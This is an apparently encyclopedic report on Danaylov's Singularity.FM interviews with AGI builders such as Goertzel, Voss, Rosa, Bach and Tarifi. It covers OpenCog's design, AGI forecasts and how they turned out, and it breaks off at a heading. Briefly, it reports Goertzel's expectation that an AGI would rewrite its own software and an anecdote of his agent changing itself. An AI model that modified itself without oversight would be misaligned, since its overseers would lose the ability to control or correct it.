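# Nikola Danaylov's Singularity.FM interviews with Ben Goertzel and other AGI builders

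## The podcast, its host and the AGI builders he interviewed

Singularity.FM is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future of technology. Nikola Danaylov, a Bulgarian-born writer and speaker in Toronto, started it in 2010 as Singularity 1 on 1, and he hosts it under the name Socrates. Over sixteen years he has interviewed novelists, biologists, philosophers and bitcoin advocates, as well as a few people who were trying to build a machine with general, human-like intelligence or who expected such a machine to turn out well. Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source AI project OpenCog, appeared in the show's first months. The entrepreneurs Peter Voss, Marek Rosa and Jad Tarifi, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared later.

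Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across most of the tasks a person can do, unlike a chess program, which does one job. The technological singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to drive change faster than people can foresee. Danaylov's *Top 10 Singularitarians of All Time* (2010) defines it more loosely, as an event or sequence of events likely to come at or after the birth of AI, and especially once AI surpasses human intelligence. A guest can expect AGI and still doubt that runaway change would follow, so a forecast for AGI is not necessarily a forecast for the singularity.

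A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies its parts (memory, reasoning, learning, attention) and how they work together. In OpenCog, an example that Goertzel began in 2008, several reasoning and learning methods share one memory. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. In the show's early years, people more often spoke of "friendly AI", as Danaylov did in his notes on Voss.

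### Danaylov and the show

Danaylov trained in politics, not computing. Singularity Weblog, where he publishes the podcast, lists a bachelor's degree in politics, philosophy and economics from the University of Toronto and a master's in political science from York University, also in Toronto. His master's thesis, *Hacking Destiny*, was about security where human and machine intelligence meet. He had moved to Canada in 1998, and according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nikola Danaylov, M.A*, he became seriously interested in the singularity at York. Earlier he had served in the Bulgarian armed forces, and in North America he studied drone warfare. He discussed this path on *Ep. 20* of Future Grind, another podcast.

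The show also grew out of a book, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which Danaylov came across in 2006. In a later pitch for a speaking contest, which appears in Podfriend's *Singularity.FM*, he said that discovering it changed his life. In Singularity Weblog's *Ray Kurzweil on How To Create A Mind* (2012), he said that without the book he would not be blogging or podcasting, and would not have gone to Singularity University, the Californian training organisation co-founded by Kurzweil, whose graduate programme he attended in 2011. He admitted to some trepidation when he interviewed Kurzweil in 2012.

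Danaylov has sometimes given 2009 as the starting year for both the blog and the podcast, but the early episodes are dated 2010. The fifth, with the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, went up on 26 September of that year, according to *Kevin Warwick* (Danaylov, 2010). The podcast's name probably changed between September 2016, when ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016) still used the old name, and May 2017, when Danaylov used "Singularity.FM" in a post on a book reading that appears alongside *Her-An Visits Nikola Danaylov and Records A Unique Interview* (Danaylov, 2017). Older episodes keep the old name in their notes.

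Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast*, the official episode list, had reached number 333 by August 2026. Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM*, a directory entry, lists 332 episodes totalling roughly 340 hours of audio, with 2013 the busiest year at 47 episodes. These counts overstate the number of interviews. Fifteen of the seventeen entries from 269 to 285 are parts of a book Danaylov was writing, and the numbered episodes also include his talks, essays, two April Fool's pranks and his appearances on other people's programmes. Going by the titles, about fifty of the 333 are not interviews he conducted. That leaves about 280, slightly fewer than the "over 300" conversations claimed in his biography.

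Danaylov runs the podcast without advertising or sponsors and asks listeners for donations. The 2012 Kurzweil interview was the first of thirty episodes for which Singularity Weblog was raising money.

### The interviews with AGI builders

The table gives the main conversations in order of date.

| Date | Episode | Guest | Position at the time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2010 | 11 | Ben Goertzel | Head of Novamente, leader of OpenCog | about 40 min |
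| 13 October 2012 | 73 | Ray Kurzweil | Inventor, about to publish *How to Create a Mind* | – |
| 4 April 2014 | 142 | Peter Voss | AI entrepreneur (A2I2, Smart Action) | 57 min |
| 4 May 2014 | 144 | Peter Voss | As above | 53 min |
| 4 March 2017 | 207 | Marek Rosa | Head of GoodAI | – |
| 14 November 2018 | 229 | Joscha Bach | Cognitive scientist | 2 h 9 min |
| 15 June 2022 | 296 | Joscha Bach | As above | 2 h 7 min |
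| 13 December 2024 | 318 | Jad Tarifi | Head of Integral AI | 2 h 3 min |
| 8 December 2025 | 326 | Jad Tarifi | As above | 1 h 47 min |

Some podcast directories give different dates for the older episodes. Play Podcasts lists both Voss interviews under May 2015, when Danaylov uploaded them again. The original posts, Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, and Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, are a year older. Anyone who checks a forecast such as "ten years from now" against the re-upload date will be off by a year.

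Danaylov interviewed Voss for a second hour because he felt the first had gone by too quickly. The first hour covered Voss's companies, his timeline and the motivation of an AGI. The second was almost entirely about philosophy: whether higher intelligence can make people moral, rational ethics, free will and consciousness.

Rosa came to AGI from video games. He founded Keen Software House, the studio behind *Space Engineers*, and then GoodAI, which researches general AI. Singularity Weblog's *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge* lists the topics he discussed with Danaylov, which included definitions of intelligence, the milestones and obstacles on the way to AGI, and the General AI Challenge. Rosa (2017) called the interview one of the most interesting he had given since starting GoodAI and praised Danaylov's view of general AI.

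Bach's two episodes cover a wider range of topics than the others, including his childhood in East Germany, the limits of mathematics and, in 2022, cosmology and the Bible. In the 2022 episode, Danaylov apologised for the four-year gap and said that a third conversation would come much sooner, but the list up to episode 333 does not contain one.

Tarifi, the co-founder of Integral AI, is the only one of the group whose episodes came out after large language models had become widely used. These models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they are the basis of today's leading AI systems. The title of his first episode is a quotation, "We Now Have All the Ingredients for AGI". Danaylov's title for the second, a year later, was a question about whether Tarifi had just announced AGI.

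Five more guests belong near this group, and each needs only a line.

- Hugo de Garis (episode 62, 2012) was an AI researcher who had moved to China early, as Goertzel had, and his episode asks whether people are building "Gods or Terminators".
- Chris Eliasmith (episode 86), a neuroscientist who builds large computer models of the brain, argued that the brain still has much to teach.
- Marvin Minsky (episode 109), one of the founders of AI as a field, dismissed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as a joke.
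- Geordie Rose (episode 117) co-founded the quantum-computer company D-Wave, and Digital Podcast's *Singularity 1 on 1* has him predicting that such machines would help to create AI.
- Suzanne Gildert (episode 206) came on to talk about Kindred AI and the prospect of non-biological sentience.

Together with the nine conversations in the table, this makes fourteen of the show's 333 episodes, or about 4%. Some other guests disagreed with the builders, so these fourteen episodes don't represent the whole show. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argued that no computer can simulate the brain (episode 169), and the linguist Noam Chomsky called the singularity science fiction (episode 123). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on the dangers of AI, appeared three times, more often than any of the builders.

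### Goertzel in October 2010

When Danaylov interviewed him, Goertzel was chief executive of two companies, Novamente (AI software) and Biomind (bioinformatics), and chief technology officer of the biopharmaceutical firm Genescient, according to the biography in *Ben Goertzel on AI and the Singularity* (Socrates, 2010). He also led OpenCog, chaired the annual AGI conference series, and was a research professor in a laboratory for brain-like intelligent systems at Xiamen University in China. Before entering the software industry, he had taught in mathematics, computer science and cognitive science departments in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. By the time of the interview, he had published a dozen scientific books and nearly ninety technical papers.

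Goertzel was also chairman of Humanity+, an organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. He advised the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and made its name by warning about AGI. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) also introduces him as the institute's former director of research. So although he was building an AGI himself, he knew the people who thought this could go badly wrong, and he was familiar with the worries about risk that other guests would later put to Danaylov.

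The interview nearly did not happen. Technical trouble forced Danaylov to reschedule it twice, and he thanked Goertzel for his patience, remarking that someone so busy might well have cancelled. They then talked for about forty minutes. Danaylov's notes name these subjects:

- Goertzel's early interest in time travel and science fiction
- his decision to start work on AGI
- his view of the timeline
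- how far AGI depends on software and how far on hardware
- funding for AI research in the United States and in China
- the singularity and humanity's chances of surviving it

That is a lot for forty minutes. Six subjects leave under seven minutes each, so none of them can have gone very deep.

Goertzel appeared on the podcast only once, in 2010. Danaylov filed three pages under his name: that interview, a 2011 article by Nikki Olson about Goertzel's idea of a holiday for the future, and *Singularity or Bust* (Danaylov, 2013), a post about a documentary. Of the Singularity.FM episodes up to number 333, only number 11 is listed under Goertzel's name. This limits the central case. Danaylov talked with Bach for more than four hours and with Tarifi for nearly four, but with Goertzel for well under one, when OpenCog was two years old and the present wave of AI had not begun. Anything Goertzel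 has said about language models, or about how his forecasts have turned out, would be in other sources.

### What the record contains

Danaylov published most of these interviews as both audio and video. He posts show notes with each one, which introduce the interview, list its topics and sometimes quote the guest. For Bach's first episode, Play Podcasts reproduces four quotations, including a definition of intelligence as "the ability to make models". The notes for Goertzel's episode list the topics but don't quote him, and the episode page has the recording but no transcript.

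A topic list is weak evidence of what a guest said. The Goertzel notes show that the two men discussed the chances of surviving the singularity, but not whether Goertzel thought the chances were good. The notes on Voss mention "his [revised] optimism and timeline for building AGI", so Voss had changed his mind, but they don't indicate in which direction or by how many years. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil on Singularity 1 on 1* (2012) includes "some criticism" of the singularity in a long list of topics, without specifying which criticism it was or how Kurzweil answered.

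Danaylov also turned the interviews into a book, *Conversations with the Future: 21 Visions for the 21st Century* (2017). It contains highlights from conversations with Kurzweil, the writer Kevin Kelly and the novelist Vernor Vinge, among others. It covers only a fraction of the roughly two hundred episodes that existed by then, and it came out too early to include Bach or Tarifi.

One of Goertzel's missing answers can be found in the documentary *Singularity or Bust*, for which Raj Dye filmed him and de Garis around Hong Kong and Xiamen in 2009. In the film, Goertzel explains how he chose his field. As a young scientist he wanted to build starships and time machines, make people live forever and create thinking machines, all at once. This proved harder than he had expected, and in his late twenties he began to put 80% of his time into thinking machines. Danaylov named this passage as his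 favourite in the film. It covers the first two subjects on Danaylov's 2010 list, and Goertzel may well have told the story in much the same way on the show, but this account comes from the film.

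## How the guests proposed to build AGI

The notes for Goertzel's 2010 episode don't describe OpenCog's design, so the account here comes from his papers on it, most of which he wrote after the interview. The other builders had quite different plans, but they all shared the premise that someone has to design the structure of a general mind, because making an existing kind of learning system larger will not produce one. This was hard to test in 2010, but by late 2026 there is a lot of evidence, and much of it is against the premise.

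### Goertzel's shared memory

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the design back to Webmind, a project of the late 1990s that aimed to run many pattern-seeking software agents across the internet. The computers of the time couldn't handle this. Goertzel's next system, Novamente, had one central store of knowledge that every thinking method worked on. Much of its code became OpenCog in 2008. CogPrime, from 2012, is the plan of the mind that OpenCog was meant to run. Because OpenCog had proved hard to use and scale up, the developers rewrote nearly all of it as Hyperon. Other researchers could build a different mind on Hyperon, but CogPrime is the default.

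Goertzel calls the store the Atomspace. It is a network of nodes and links in which, unlike in an ordinary network, a link can join more than two things and can point to another link. For example, if one link records that cats chase mice, a second link can connect that statement to Ann to record that she believes it. Nodes and links are both called "Atoms", and each can have numbers or types attached.

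Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, and MeTTa programs are also stored in the Atomspace. In a small example from the Hyperon paper, the Atomspace holds three facts (Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat, Sophia is a robot), and the query "x is a robot", where x is a blank, returns Sophia. The same matching operation can find programs, so a program can find and rewrite other programs or itself. Goertzel wants this because he expects an AGI to improve its own methods.

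CogPrime adds perceptions to the store as new Atoms. It then reasons about which action would probably achieve a goal in the present situation. In the background, it also forms new concepts and relationships from old ones, without a goal directing the process.

### A worked example of the logic

The reasoning method is called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). It attaches two numbers to each statement, rather than treating it as either true or false as ordinary logic does. Strength is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Confidence measures how certain that estimate is and rises with the amount of evidence. A single term such as "bird" also has a strength, which is the probability that a randomly chosen object in the given context is a bird.

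Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard rule for deduction, which goes from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C":

s(AC) = s(AB) · s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) · (s(C) − s(B) · s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Suppose the context is a nature reserve, and let A be the animals at one pond, B birds, and C animals that can fly. Suppose also that 80% of the pond animals are birds (s(AB) = 0.8) and 90% of birds can fly (s(BC) = 0.9). Across the whole reserve, 50% of the animals are birds (s(B) = 0.5) and 60% can fly (s(C) = 0.6).

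Flying birds make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the pond animals. The other 20% are not birds, and for them the rule uses the figures for the whole reserve. Flying birds are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the reserve's animals, which leaves 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 that fly but are not birds, such as bats. Half of the reserve's animals are not birds, so 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% of the non-birds fly. That adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 at the pond, so the answer is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

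So the system would put the chance that a random animal from the pond can fly at 78%. Nobody has counted how many of the pond animals fly, so this estimate assumes that birds at the pond are as likely to fly as other birds, and likewise for non-birds. If a farmer keeps ducks with clipped wings there, 78% is too high, and the system could not detect the error from its four input numbers.

Goertzel concedes that the assumption is crude and offers another rule that treats concepts as circles in a space of features. With the same premises, this rule gives 0.72, a six-point difference due entirely to the change of assumption.

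The strengths of single terms are also a weak point because they depend on context. In Goertzel's example, "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics. When these strengths are very uncertain, the standard rule reduces to s(AB) · s(BC), which is again 0.72 here. PLN then behaves much like NARS, a rival logic by Pei Wang, who had worked on Novamente. For deduction, strength multiplied by confidence is the same in both systems. Goertzel reached this result about the formulas through rough analysis and small calculations, which don't show whether PLN can reason well with millions of facts.

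### Attention, evolution and synergy

Choosing which facts to combine is hard when there are millions of them. CogPrime does this with Economic Attention Allocation. Each Atom has a short-term and a long-term importance, and importance spreads along the links. Atoms whose short-term importance passes a threshold make up the system's working memory. If a camera picks up a heron, "heron" becomes important, then "bird", then "can fly", leaving a short list of premises for the logic to try. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), the scheme also uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens the links between things that are active together.

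CogPrime uses evolutionary program learning to learn skills, because logic is a poor way to learn them. The main method, MOSES, produces useful programs without anyone writing them by hand. It keeps a population of short programs, scores each one on how well it does a task, and makes new candidates from the better ones, repeating this over many rounds.

Any of these methods can get stuck. Goertzel's central hypothesis, which he calls cognitive synergy, is that a stuck method can translate its half-finished work into a form that another method can use to help. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* gives the example of PLN and MOSES, which mostly work with concepts already in the store. When they get stuck, it may help to run a different process that groups or blends existing concepts into new ones for them to use. If the grouping is poor, PLN or MOSES can in turn add links that give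 that process more to work with. Goertzel and colleagues also have other pairings in mind, such as using a simulation to test a candidate program with little effort before a robot tries it.

This is plausible, and people do something like it when they draw a diagram of a problem they can't solve in words. But the evidence is thin. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel et al., 2011) presented synergy as a hypothesis, and the 2017 paper left a detailed account of it in the full design for later. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Ke and colleagues) described the abilities expected from a completely implemented CogPrime after suitable experience and education. That makes the claim hard to refute, because a disappointing result from a partial system can always be blamed on the missing parts.

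### Voss, Rosa and Bach

Peter Voss wanted to build AGI around one learning method, whereas Goertzel wanted to combine many. In *Essentials of General Intelligence*, a 2007 book chapter, Voss argued for a single integrated system that finds patterns in a stream of data and stores them in a network that grows as it learns. Programmers would supply the general ability to learn, and the system would then acquire knowledge of particular fields through experience and teaching. It would use new facts at once, without a separate round of training. This design avoids the problem of getting many methods to work together, but it depends entirely on the one method being right. In relying on a single method, Voss was closer to today's neural-network builders than Goertzel was, although he expected to need far less data than they do.

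Marek Rosa's proposal was mainly about the order in which a machine should learn. At GoodAI he favoured gradual, guided learning, in which a teacher sets simple tasks and then harder ones, and the system reuses each skill in learning the next. A child who can already subtract has most of what long division requires and doesn't have to work out both at once. The first round of the General AI Challenge, in 2017, was about this kind of learning. But a good curriculum only helps a learner that keeps its old skills and recognises when they apply, and nobody had yet built such a learner. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training wipes out earlier learning.

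Joscha Bach defined intelligence on the show in 2018 as the ability to make models. This definition doesn't explain what would motivate a machine to make them. In his MicroPsi architecture, which follows the work of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, the motivation comes from the agent's needs. Some are bodily, such as energy, and others are mental, such as reducing uncertainty or becoming more competent. An unmet need creates an urge, and the urges compete to set the current goal. A few general settings, such as the level of arousal, control how closely the agent looks at its surroundings and how easily it switches goals. In Bach's account, an emotion is a pattern of these settings, not a separate module. OpenCog's developers later adopted Dörner's theory for their own system's drives and emotions.

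### Tarifi's design and his claim of December 2025

Jad Tarifi's design dates from the era of large language models (LLMs), but he presents it as a departure from them. In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) describes an "abstraction-first" world model, an internal picture of how things work that the system uses to predict the effects of its actions. The model compresses what it learns into general concepts and works out the details again when it needs them, much as a student who remembers why a formula holds can recover it in an exam.

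The model is part of a learning loop. The system plans, acts, and turns the results into its own training data. It then "dreams", a phase in which it consolidates memories, and updates its own weights, the numbers inside the network that hold what it has learned. An ordinary LLM's weights stay fixed while people use it. Tarifi says his system updates its weights without catastrophic forgetting. If so, he has solved a problem that Rosa's approach also needed to solve.

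In December 2025 Integral AI announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company set three criteria for AGI:

- The system teaches itself new skills in unfamiliar fields, with no existing dataset and no human help.
- It does so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
- It uses no more energy to learn a skill than a person would.

Integral AI said in its announcement that robots learned new skills in real settings without supervision, but it didn't name the skills or the tests, or give any scores. It also gave no figure for the energy criterion, though this would be easy to quantify. For comparison, an adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 2 kilowatt-hours over a hundred hours of practice. Tarifi called the model "still in its infancy", and no outside group appears to have published an evaluation in the year since the announcement.

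OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a comparable claim in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that this claim was also vague, because Brockman gave no definition or threshold. But the society could still compare GPT-6 Astra with a long table of proposed tests, which nobody can do for Tarifi's model, because GPT-6 Astra had results such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer.

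### Does AGI need a designed architecture?

Goertzel doesn't think scaling LLMs will produce general intelligence, by which he means the ability to go far beyond the training data. In the Hyperon paper, he and his colleagues accept that LLMs can do a very broad range of tasks, but they attribute this to training data that covers most of what people care about in daily life. A system trained on such broad data can look general even if it goes only slightly beyond it. They argue that more data and computing power would widen the coverage without enabling LLMs to go far beyond it. They conclude that LLMs, "or anything centered on these", will not reach human level, though LLMs may be useful parts of a larger system.

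His co-author Alexey Potapov gave the example of a game played on two boards, where moves on one affect the other, and an LLM that can call a strong game-playing program for each board. He argued that the LLM couldn't coordinate the two programs because it doesn't understand the positions or what the programs are doing. In his view, a general system needs a shared representation that all its parts can read, and the Atomspace is meant to provide one. Potapov allowed that one enormous network might in principle learn such a representation, but he thought this would take far more data and computing power than are available.

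Some of these claims were specific enough to be proved wrong. The paper argued that LLMs would struggle to produce "groundbreaking mathematical theorems" because they mostly recycle existing knowledge. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Although people chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, it is very hard to describe that proof as recycling.

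ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of Goertzel's point about going beyond the data. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, and the system has to work out the goal, how the environment works and what to do. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI. But the results are evidence against the view that LLM-based systems can't go far beyond what they have already seen.

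The architects' rivals are also well ahead in general use. In mid-November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed the leading models as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and two from Google. All come from the LLM tradition, and none was made by a guest in Danaylov's group.

The architects' best reply is that these systems are no longer just LLMs. The two September scores are good evidence for this, because the same model scored 37 percentage points higher when its reasoning was kept between requests. This memory is part of the structure around the network, and Goertzel and colleagues had complained in 2023 that LLMs lack a proper working memory. Agents add more structure. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here*, describes a popular open-source "harness", a program that lets a language model carry out tasks by itself and receive instructions through chat apps. Such programs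 typically give the model tools, stored notes and a loop in which it plans, acts and checks the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also went through a proof checker, which is a traditional symbolic program.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that scaling would not lead to AGI, took GPT-6 Astra as a vindication. In a post that gleem quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus noted that the model explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models during some of its most impressive work. Before GPT-6 came out, his *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* had listed heads of AI companies who seemed to be losing faith in pure scaling, including OpenAI's Sam Altman. Investors are also still backing alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers researchers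 pursuing world models, reinforcement learning or a mix of neural and symbolic methods.

This reply supports only part of the premise. Memory, tools and symbols do help, and anyone who claimed in 2023 that a bigger network alone would be enough has had to qualify that claim. But engineers have added far less structure than CogPrime has, with its separate machinery for logic, attention, evolution and concept formation. The systems still rely mainly on a trained network at the centre, an arrangement that Goertzel and colleagues expected to fail. If Marcus is right about the symbolic world models, it also matters that the network writes them itself when it needs them, without an architect having to specify their form in advance.

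A small result from outside the group makes a better case for symbolic methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a puzzle solver they built without a neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, using an evolutionary method somewhat like MOSES. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, it scored 13.33% at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it reached 31.53% in the official contest. The largest LLM-based systems score much higher, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. But their solver shows that designed methods can be extremely cheap and can add something to a neural network.

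### What Hyperon has shown by 2026

Hyperon has no comparable score. Its most visible product in 2026 is OmegaClaw, which Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, describes as an agent loop that joins LLMs to a knowledge graph in the Atomspace and runs reasoning and pattern matching over that graph. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The symbolic part gives the agent more long-term memory and more sense of its own history than a plain coding agent has. Goertzel calls it "not yet an AGI". According to ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, the framework keeps an auditable record of its reasoning, and its core is about 200 lines of MeTTa. With a core that small, much of what an OmegaClaw agent can do presumably comes from the LLM, even if the theory puts something else at the centre.

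The reported successes are anecdotes so far. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes an OmegaClaw agent called Max that applies an abstract mathematical paper on honesty to its own past behaviour and changes itself accordingly. The story is interesting, but it comes from the agent's maker, and without a comparison we can't know whether an ordinary LLM agent with a notebook would have done the same.

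Goertzel seems well aware of the gap. After the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, he and his colleagues worked out a plan to close it. They would start with a group of OmegaClaw agents, add one mechanism from the research papers, measure what changes, and then keep or drop it. When they began, they found that they didn't yet have a set of tests to measure with. Goertzel also raises the objection that general intelligence might appear only when all twenty mechanisms are in place. He answers that a good mechanism should improve at least some measurements on its own, even if the large gain comes later.

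The plan includes an experiment to test cognitive synergy, which the idea has needed since 2011. To study three mechanisms, the team would run eight versions of the system: with none of them, with each one alone, with each pair and with all three. Two mechanisms have synergy if together they improve the results by more than the sum of their separate gains. If they improve the results by less than that, they overlap or get in each other's way. Goertzel lists ways the project could fail, including that the mechanisms "might fail to synergize", and writes that the benefit "remains to be demonstrated".

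## When they expected AGI and why they thought it would be safe

Goertzel has been giving dates for AGI for twenty years, and the early ones have passed. Socrates's show notes for the October 2010 interview don't include Goertzel's answer, but Goertzel made public forecasts shortly before and after it.

### Goertzel's dates

The New Atlantis (2009), covering that year's Singularity Summit, reported that Goertzel recalled his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he now had seven years left, which kept his date at 2016. His estimate had been ten years "if we really tried", and he finished by asking for money and C++ programmers. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) reports that he said he had a detailed plan for a human-level thinking machine, and that following it for about a decade would produce one.

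Goertzel made more forecasts in the years after ChatGPT. He gave one range in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023), and a slightly later one to the journalist John Koetsier in early 2024. In Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he defined AGI as a machine with the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* reported what he told a summit in Panama that year. He made his two most recent forecasts in his own article, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026), and in a debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of AI. The transcript is in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, and Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* dates the episode to 19 May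 2026.

| Date | Where | Forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Talk, recalled in The New Atlantis | Ten years to a positive singularity, if people really tried | 2016 |
| 2009 | Singularity Summit, in The New Atlantis | Seven years left | 2016 |
| 2011 | Interview with Dambrot | About a decade of following his plan | 2021 |
| July 2023 | SuperDataScience | Three to seven years | 2026–2030 |
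| Early 2024 | Interview with Koetsier | Three to eight years | 2027–2032 |
| 2024 | Panama summit, in Al-Sibai | Most likely 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | 2029–2030 |
| January 2026 | Article by Goertzel | Best guess 2027–28, with 2026 "possible, not probable" | 2027–2028 |
| May 2026 | Debate with Shapira | 2029, but perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2029 |

In 2011 Goertzel still expected AGI in ten years, as he had in 2006. Since 2023 his central date has stayed at roughly 2028 to 2030, so the expected wait has shortened by about three years. I wouldn't read much into differences of a single year, though, because his best guess moved by a year or more between January and May 2026.

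### What would count as a miss

Taken literally, the forecasts for 2016 and 2021 were wrong, since nobody had anything close to AGI in either year. The 2016 forecast was further off than it seems, because the singularity promised in its title goes beyond AGI.

When Shapira suggested that Goertzel's forecast had been about a decade early, Goertzel defended it as conditional. He remembered the title of his talk as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He said humanity didn't try until ChatGPT shocked the people who control the money, and Shapira agreed.

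This is a fair reading of the words, but it leaves the forecast with very little content. If people began trying when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the ten years will end in late 2032. The 2006 forecast then can't fail before that date, and AGI in 2029 would count as a success for someone who had said 2016. Most of the money also went into LLMs, not OpenCog, whose developers later had to rewrite nearly all of their software. I suspect the 2011 plan would have taken more than a decade even with generous funding, though nobody tested this.

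Goertzel once told the interviewer Sander Olson that he saw an 80% chance of AGI within ten years given about $3 million a year, and an 80% chance within twenty years without it. The twenty-year forecast is more useful because, if it proved wrong, nobody could blame a lack of funding. The $3 million estimate looks far too low now that trillion-dollar companies are working on the problem and people still dispute whether they have solved it.

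In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, with no such condition. He based these dates mainly on projected growth in computing power. Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try. Goertzel answered that the curves already reflected effort, because investors only invest heavily in a technology once it has proved itself, and the past data include that pattern. So if there is no AGI by the end of 2029, Kurzweil's prediction will have been wrong.

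Goertzel accepts the 2029 date but thinks 2045 is much too late. He expects a human-level AGI to make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own software, and then to improve the chips it runs on. That would make it significantly superhuman within six to twelve months and far beyond people one or two years later, around 2031 to 2032. He says it might take months rather than a week because a sensible AGI would be cautious about modifying its own mind.

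Peter Voss can't be scored in the same way, because Danaylov's 2014 notes give no dates for his revised timeline.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Greg Brockman of OpenAI believes that AGI has arrived, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same in September 2026. If they are right, it came three years earlier than Kurzweil predicted and near the start of the window in Goertzel's 2023 forecast. AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, replied that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

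Goertzel told Koetsier that his standard was a really smart human on their best day. Today's AI easily meets that standard in mathematics, and the Riemann hypothesis is one example. In September OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company says an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Both are Clay Millennium Prize problems. In January Goertzel had predicted that AI would contribute to long-standing open problems in 2026, possibly including some on the Clay list. This is the best forecast he has made, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 view that LLMs would struggle to produce groundbreaking theorems.

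AI does less well at practical work. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The society also points out that a different, stronger model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes solution, and that no single system can necessarily do everything that several can do between them. I think AI in December 2026 exceeds Goertzel's standard in some fields and falls short of it in others, so his forecasts from 2023 onwards remain open.

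A stricter definition can move the date by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) compares three groups of forecasters. The AI Futures Project gives dates for an automated coder, an AI that can take over the coding at an AI lab, but not for AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, requires a system to beat top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050, though its members answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

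Even a system that met LEAP's definition might not satisfy Goertzel. He told Koetsier that AI might make 80% to 95% of jobs obsolete without being AGI, because most paid work repeats what someone has already done. He admitted he had assumed that such a large economic effect would need AGI. He looks for a machine that can "imagine and pivot and learn wild new things", which is much harder to measure than the number of jobs made obsolete.

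### The "Scary Idea"

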